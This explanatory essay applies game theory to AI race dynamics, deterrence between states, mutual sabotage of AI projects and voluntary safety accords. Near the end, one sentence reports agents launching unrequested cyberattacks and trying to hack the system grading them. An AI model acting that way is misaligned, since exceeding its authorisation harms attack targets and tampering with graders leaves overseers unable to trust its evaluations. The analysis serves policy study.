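The ratio can also depend on the welfare standard. Roughgarden and Tardos discuss a game in which each job chooses a machine and its cost is the number of jobs on that machine. With ten jobs and ten machines, the best outcome puts one job on each machine. It is also an equilibrium for every job to pick a machine at random. Each job then shares its machine with 0.9 others on average, so the expected total cost is 1.9 times the best possible. But the busiest machine has about 2.75 jobs on average, so the ratio is about 2.75 if we judge the outcome by the worst-off job. As the numbers of jobs and machines grow together, the ratio for total cost stays below 2, while the ratio for the worst-off job grows without limit.

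### Whose payoffs count, and how much

Adding up payoffs requires a judgement about how to compare them between people, and that judgement cannot be derived from the equilibrium. If all of Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by 10, Row's best replies stay the same because Row compares only their own payoffs. But the outcome with the highest total payoff is now the one in which Row defects and Column cooperates, with a total of 50 compared with 33 for mutual cooperation. The players' choices cannot show whether Row's payoffs should count for ten times as much.

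Even when everyone's payoffs are on the same scale, as with minutes of driving, we still have to choose how to combine them into a judgement of the outcome. In Braess's network, the plan with the lowest average time gives 500 drivers a 45-minute journey and the other 3,500 a journey of 67.5 minutes. Without the new road, everyone's journey takes 65 minutes. The plan is slightly better than closing the road if we judge by average time, but it is worse for the worst-off drivers, and most drivers would vote against it.

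Judging an outcome also requires deciding whether people outside the game count. Suppose the two firms described earlier set prices instead of outputs, and customers buy from the cheaper one. Each unit still costs 1 to make, and customers buy 13 minus the price. If both firms charge the same price above 1, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less. The only equilibrium is for both to charge 1 and make no profit.

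As in the price wars mentioned earlier, the firms lose and their customers gain. A customer gains the difference between the most they would have paid for a unit and what they did pay. The table adds up these gains and the profits of both firms:

| How the firms behave | Price | Units sold | Profits | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to limit output | 7 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
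| Each chooses its own output | 5 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Each chooses its own price | 1 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Whether price competition leads to a good outcome depends on whose gains are counted. It eliminates all the profit the firms could have earned, so a cartel would be better if only the firms counted. If customers count equally, price competition produces the highest possible total gain, so its price of anarchy is 1 and a cartel should be banned.

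Counting more people can reverse the ranking again. Suppose making each unit causes pollution that costs the neighbours 8. The totals become 6 for the cartel, 0 when firms choose outputs and −24 when they choose prices. The firms' equilibrium is the same throughout, because they don't take the customers' gain or the neighbours' loss into account.

### Equilibria that no group wants to leave

Some game theorists have tried to define stability so that it rules out joint improvements. In 1959 Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium. In the version Dubey uses, no group of players can make some member better off and none worse off by changing strategies together while everyone else keeps theirs. This applies to the group of all players too, so every strong equilibrium is Pareto-efficient.

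But many games have no strong equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because a single player would gain by deviating from any outcome except mutual defection, and both players would gain by deviating from that one together. Dubey showed that, apart from special cases, all players in a strong equilibrium of a finite game use pure strategies. Games whose only equilibria are mixed therefore almost never have a strong one.

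Strong equilibrium also rejects outcomes because of joint moves that would not last. Coalition-proof equilibrium, proposed by Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, ignores such moves. A group's departure counts against an agreement only if no smaller group within it would then want to make a further departure that meets the same condition. Mutual defection passes because a joint switch to cooperation would not last. In a two-player game, the coalition-proof equilibria are the Nash equilibria that are not Pareto-worse than another Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, only hunting stag together passes, which is also the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

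Coalition-proof equilibria exist in more games than strong ones, but they can be inefficient, as mutual defection is in the prisoner's dilemma, and games with three or more players may still have none. Suppose three people vote on how to divide 90. Any division that at least two of them name takes effect, and if no two agree, nobody gets anything. Under any division, two of the three get at most 60 between them, and both could get more by agreeing to share the whole 90. Neither would then gain by breaking that agreement, so the original division is not coalition-proof. The person left out can in turn offer one of the other two a better deal, so the new division is not coalition-proof either, and the same is true of every other division.

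Neither strong equilibrium nor coalition-proof equilibrium takes account of people outside the game. When the two firms compete on price, both charging 1 is not a strong equilibrium, because both would earn more if they raised their prices to 7 together. It is coalition-proof, because the joint rise would not last: each firm would then undercut the other. If outcomes are judged only by whether the firms could both do better, their inability to keep to a price of 7 is a defect of the market, but it saves their customers 6 on every unit they would have bought at that price.

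## Equilibrium arguments about AI races and deterrence

Many arguments about the race to build more capable AI are arguments about equilibrium. People say that any developer would be worse off if it slowed down alone, or that governments will hold back because they fear each other's response. Such predictions can come to be treated as recommendations or evaluations without anyone noticing, and a small example helps to keep the three apart.

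### An invented race

In this example with invented numbers, two developers, Row and Column, each choose to go fast or to be careful. If both are careful, each gets 5. If only one goes fast, the chance of disaster is 0.2, and otherwise the fast one gets 10 and the careful one gets nothing. If both go fast, the chance of disaster is 0.3, and otherwise each gets 5. In a disaster, each developer loses *L*, whoever caused it.

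A lone fast developer therefore expects 8 − 0.2*L*, and its careful rival expects −0.2*L*. If both go fast, each expects 3.5 − 0.3*L*. These are Row's expected payoffs for three values of *L*:

| | *L* = 10 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Only Row fast** | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **Only Column fast** | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| **Both fast** | 0.5 | −2.5 | −8.5 |

At *L* = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both going fast is the only equilibrium. At *L* = 20 it is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching the other. At *L* = 40, being careful is better whatever the other developer does. More generally, both being careful is an equilibrium if *L* is at least 15, and both going fast is an equilibrium if *L* is at most 35.

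The forecast thus depends on *L*, but whatever the value of *L*, each developer is worse off when both go fast than when both are careful, by 1.5 + 0.3*L*.

At *L* = 20, Row should be careful only if the probability that Column will be careful is above 0.6. Going fast is risk-dominant until *L* reaches about 21.7, so two developers who would each prefer that both be careful may still race because each is unsure the other will be careful.

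The forecast also depends on how much danger each developer adds. If Column is already going fast, Row raises the chance of disaster only from 0.2 to 0.3 by joining in. If the chance were instead 0.3 with either one or two fast developers, Row would gain 3.5 by joining, however large *L* was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that when the winner gains a sizeable advantage, the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

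Developers may also disagree about the danger. If Row thinks *L* is 10 and Column thinks it is 40, Row goes fast and Column is careful, and each makes a best reply given its own estimate. The more worried developer then loses the race and still faces a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

### Models of the race

The best-known formal model of an AI race is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each developer *i* has a capability *cᵢ* and chooses a safety level *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The developer with the highest *cᵢ* − *sᵢ* wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

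Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and care only about winning. If one is ahead by 0.3, it can choose a safety level just under 0.3 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. The chance of disaster is then about 70 per cent. If the two are equally capable, each undercuts the other's safety level until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. Both get nothing, although each would have had an even chance of the prize if both had chosen full safety and a coin toss had decided the winner. The model predicts how much safety will remain under competition, and the chance of disaster is a standard for judging that outcome.

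Other models add the option of waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study two states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. The trailing state holds back from risky technology until it has caught up if the two are only moderately hostile, or if it is too weak to have much chance. A trailing state that is highly hostile and close behind will cut corners to gain an advantage. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls.

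They also find that making a technology safer can be partly or wholly self-defeating, because states respond by taking more risks. In the invented race at *L* = 20, for example, two developers who trust each other can both be careful and face no risk. If safety research halves both chances of disaster, to 0.1 for one fast developer and 0.15 for two, a lone fast developer expects 7 instead of 4, so both being careful is no longer an equilibrium. Both go fast, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent.

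In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other's progress. A firm's capability grows at a rate of up to 1, while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* below 1. If either firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the lower rate *β* with its rival's. The firms race if both go at full speed, and pace if both move along the threshold at rate *g*, which carries no risk.

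Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In the simplest case, the hazard (the rate at which disaster threatens) is constant above the threshold. If the hazard is below that amount, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. If the hazard exceeds this larger amount, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these limits, both are equilibria. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms will pace at a much lower hazard.

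These three ranges resemble those of the invented race, but the first is not a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is too low for pacing to be an equilibrium, both firms expect higher profits from racing than from pacing. When both would profit more from pacing, pacing is an equilibrium because each firm would see the other speed up and could respond. This comparison covers only the firms' profits, though, and a disaster may harm other people far more than the firms. Pacing may therefore be better for society even at levels of danger where both firms prefer to race.

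Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest detection delay at which firms can still sustain pacing. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 3, which they use in one illustration, the limit is about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. One unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Pacing can also fail if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

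An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational. Faster detection usually helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

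In the 2016 model, by contrast, Armstrong and his co-authors found that developers who know more about each other's capabilities may take greater risks. Each developer chooses its safety level only once, so it can use what it knows to decide how much safety to give up, but it cannot later reward a rival's restraint or respond to its haste. Whether transparency helps therefore depends on whether developers can still change their safety levels after seeing what the others do.

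None of these models can forecast a real race without estimates of the danger and of how developers see it. Even a correct forecast would not settle whether the outcome is good, as the numbers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show. Suppose two companies choose only between always being safe and always being unsafe, and an unsafe company loses everything with probability *p*. Each company expects 59 if both are safe and 68(1 − *p*) if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it expects 121.6(1 − *p*) and the safe one gets 5.4.

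If *p* is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. Above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between those values both outcomes are equilibria. When *p* is below about 0.13, 68(1 − *p*) is greater than 59, so the companies do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe. Between 0.13 and 0.515, they do worse if both are unsafe. The predicted behaviour is therefore the same in these two ranges, but whether it is a good outcome differs, even if only the two companies count.

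The experiment found that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that language models playing a version of the same game followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Why a race need not be inevitable

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma that "structurally locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium". It gives each economy *i* a security utility of *mᵢ* − *ψmⱼ*, where *mᵢ* is its own capability, *mⱼ* is its rival's, and *ψ* measures how much the rival's capability hurts it. Each economy always gains by raising its own capability, so the formula guarantees that both will race.

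The formula contains no cost of disaster. In the invented race, this would be like setting *L* to zero to predict what the developers will do, then restoring it to judge the result. The reason *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives for this is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. Leaders may well think this way, but that reason depends on their beliefs and priorities, which could be mistaken or change after an accident.

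Other researchers doubt that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a leading country and a laggard, and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and underestimate its risks, and that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race.

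Talk about a race could have the same effect. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. In the invented race at *L* = 20, Row is careful if it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Column will be careful. If a speech about winning lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, Row goes fast, so the speech has helped to cause a race even though neither the technology nor anyone's payoffs have changed.

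Talk can also make the prize seem larger. If Row comes to believe that a lone winner gets 15 rather than 10, it expects 8 from going fast against a careful rival at *L* = 20, so it would go fast even if it trusted Column to be careful.

Defenders of such talk can answer that it describes a race already under way, and that keeping quiet would not slow anybody down. At *L* = 10 they are right, since Row goes fast whatever it believes about Column. At *L* = 40, a speech that changed only Row's beliefs about Column would do no harm, because Row would be careful anyway. In the middle range, Row's choice depends on what it expects Column to do, so a prediction of either racing or caution can bring about what it predicts. The disagreement about race talk is therefore partly about how bad developers think a disaster would be.

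Even if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium argument can show only that developers will race under the present rules, which people can change. At *L* = 10, a penalty of more than 1 for going fast makes it an equilibrium for both developers to be careful, and a penalty of more than 2.5 makes being careful best whatever the other developer does. A penalty between 1 and 2.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the developers could still race if they did not trust each other.

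### Why a race need not be justified

Suppose *L* is 10 and both developers will certainly race. Advice to go fast is then correct for a developer that cares only about its own payoff. This does not show that going fast is justified, because the table omits the effects on everyone else.

Suppose a disaster also causes a loss of 1,000 to the rest of the world. If Column is going fast, Row gains 2.5 by going fast too, but this raises the chance of disaster by 0.1, an expected loss of 100 to other people. If Column is careful, Row gains 1 by going fast, and other people lose 200 on average. The developers ignore these losses, so the equilibrium is unchanged, but someone who counts them could hardly defend going fast in either case by saying it is a best reply.

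The more serious defence is that a careful developer makes the race safer by taking part. Suppose Column is reckless enough to have a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it races alone, and Row's participation lowers this to 30 per cent, perhaps because Column copies Row's safety standards. By joining, Row reduces the rest of the world's expected loss by 100. This could justify taking part, but the argument depends on how Row affects the risk, which is a factual question that equilibrium analysis cannot settle.

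Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic, the AI company he runs, by arguing that its safety research and practices spread to other companies, partly because they attract job candidates whom its competitors also want to hire. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says that Anthropic has reduced the overall risk if the strategy works as intended. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *Against racing to AGI* would give more weight to that acceleration. If a careful newcomer makes other companies hurry, its own good safety record is not enough to show that it has lowered the risk.

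A democracy may similarly think that an authoritarian state's victory would be worse than a somewhat greater risk of disaster. This is a possible view, but it adds another outcome to the ranking and needs its own defence. The fact that each government does best by racing against the other cannot provide that defence, because it would give an authoritarian government the same reason to race.

### Deterrence and surprise attack

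Governments might instead deter each other from racing by threatening to respond. The theory of such threats comes mostly from the nuclear age. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears the other is about to. Each may also know that the other has this fear, which gives him more reason to shoot first.

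Two nuclear states can be in the same position. Suppose a state loses 60 if it strikes, because of the damage it suffers in return. A state that waits loses 100 if the other side strikes and nothing otherwise. Both sides waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both striking. A state expects to lose less by striking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 per cent.

Now suppose both sides put missiles on submarines that would survive a surprise attack. A state that strikes would then expect much heavier retaliation and a loss of, say, 95. It should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 95 per cent likely, so peace can last even if the states are much more suspicious of each other than before.

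Schelling concluded that weapons aimed at cities can be more stabilising than weapons aimed at missiles. A state that can destroy its enemy's missiles has a reason to strike first, and the enemy has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. Weapons that can only kill civilians give neither side a reason to strike first. An arrangement can therefore be stable because its failure would be so terrible, but this stability does not make it good.

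### Mutual sabotage of AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to AI. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

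Sabotage could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally to bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think states cannot realistically protect large data centres from all of these. They therefore regard MAIM as the default situation between AI superpowers and describe it as "potentially stable".

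Whether the threat deters a state depends on how likely the attack is to work. Suppose a state gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses 5 if rivals disable the project. It will go ahead unless rivals have more than a two-thirds chance of disabling the project. To do so, a rival must discover the project, decide to act in time and carry out the attack successfully. If each of these steps is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, the chance of all three is only 51 per cent, which is too low to deter the state.

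The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose the project's success would lower the rival's payoff by 20, and an attack has an even chance of preventing this. The attack then reduces the rival's expected loss from the project by 10. It is worthwhile if attacking lowers the rival's payoff by 4, but not if the danger of starting a war raises that loss to 12. In the second case, a state that foresees the rival's decision will not take the threat seriously.

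*Against racing to AGI* raises several of these difficulties, arguing that sabotage would probably slow a project rather than stop it, that attacks could escalate, and that the whole arrangement could be unstable. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before any harm is done, based on its judgement of what is happening inside another country's data centres. It may mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance, or fail to notice a secret bid.

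The fear of sabotage can also give states a reason to hide their projects or finish them sooner, which would make their rivals more inclined to attack early. Schelling described the same problem with an armed householder and an armed burglar, each of whom may shoot first for fear that the other will.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise much of this and propose ways to make MAIM more stable. They say states should make clear which acts would bring which responses, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets. These proposals strengthen the case for deterrence, but they also make MAIM less of a default. If it needs detailed agreements and inspections to work,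 it faces some of the same obstacles as a treaty to slow AI development, although the threat of sabotage gives states another reason to accept inspection.

### Stable and safe

Even a very stable arrangement can fail by accident. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Neither government had any new reason to start a war that night. If an arrangement is an equilibrium, nobody gains by choosing to leave it, but machines can still break down and people can still misread them.

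If an arrangement has a chance *p* of failing each year, and the years are independent, its chance of failing at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 1 per cent chance of failure each year means a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one failure over ten years, 39.5 per cent over fifty and 63.4 per cent over a hundred. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance over fifty years is 4.9 per cent. Even 4.9 per cent may be far too high if failure means a nuclear war or the loss of control over an AI system.

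A long period without war is weaker evidence that deterrence is safe than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent, they would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for those 77 years.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that it should be compared with the alternatives, not with perfect safety. If an unrestrained race would end in disaster 30 per cent of the time, as in the invented example, a ten-year standoff with a 1 per cent yearly risk is much safer, provided it ends well. After about 35 years, the standoff's cumulative risk would exceed that of the race, so the argument for a standoff depends on a plan for ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is not meant to last for decades, and that states should use the time to develop ways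 of verifying what their rivals are doing.

### Whether restraint will come

The two developers in the invented race may not find a way to be careful, even if both would be better off. Some leaders of AI companies have said that they would like to find one. *Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

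These statements fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, since in both games each player prefers everyone being careful to everyone racing. To tell the games apart, one would have to ask whether a company would stay careful if it were sure that its rivals would. Even a company that sincerely answered "yes" might race if it doubted its rivals. If it had five rivals and needed to be 60 per cent sure that all of them would be careful, it would have to be about 90 per cent sure of each, assuming they decided independently.

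In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks and tried to hack the system that graded them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

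Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, which is roughly what one would expect if its leaders saw the situation as a stag hunt. A company loses fairly little by admitting evaluators if its rivals refuse to, but it could lose its position by slowing down alone. Evaluators can also make later restraint easier, because they can check whether a company is keeping its promises.

Such checks matter because Aumann's objection to unenforced promises applies to the invented race at *L* = 20. A developer that intends to go fast there gets 4 instead of −2.5 if its rival believes its promise to be careful.

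According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from public release. Holding back releases could reduce harm from the public's use of AI, but not the risk of accidents during training and testing. It would also widen the gap between the capabilities a company has and those its rivals can see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a wider gap makes pacing harder to sustain.

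Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Governments were less receptive to Amodei's proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

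On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

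The accord may still improve safety, since a company that finds a fault in its own model has its own reasons to fix it. It could also give companies more confidence in each other if their auditors are strict and report what they find. But the reported terms do not limit how fast companies may develop AI or penalise a company that breaks its promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a promise to be careful would not last, just as the voluntary moratorium on hiring law clerks did not.

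The same numbers can be used to argue that restraint needs enforcement. At *L* = 10, a penalty has to exceed 2.5 to make being careful best in all cases. If inspectors catch a fast developer only half the time, it has to exceed 5. Without inspectors, fast developers go undetected, so no penalty can be imposed on them, however severe. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary moratorium between states on similar grounds. They argue that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification each side would continue in secret for fear that the other was doing so.

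By November, Amodei was asking for legislation as well as voluntary action. His second essay proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether Anthropic stops therefore depends on its own estimate of the danger, and a rival with a lower estimate might carry on.

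*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives some support to the view that companies could slow down without a law. In its model, self-interested firms can sustain a slower pace if the hazard is high enough and they can see each other's progress soon enough. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe another kind of bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The two states need no outside enforcer if each prefers this exchange to a race. But in both models restraint is possible only under certain conditions, and even then mutual benefit does not ensure that the parties will choose it.

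Slowing down may also not benefit everyone. A delay may hurt patients waiting for treatments that AI could help discover. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead. An agreement to slow down could reduce the danger to the public but also harm customers, as the two firms' agreement to limit output does. The companies' willingness to keep such an agreement would not show which effect was larger.
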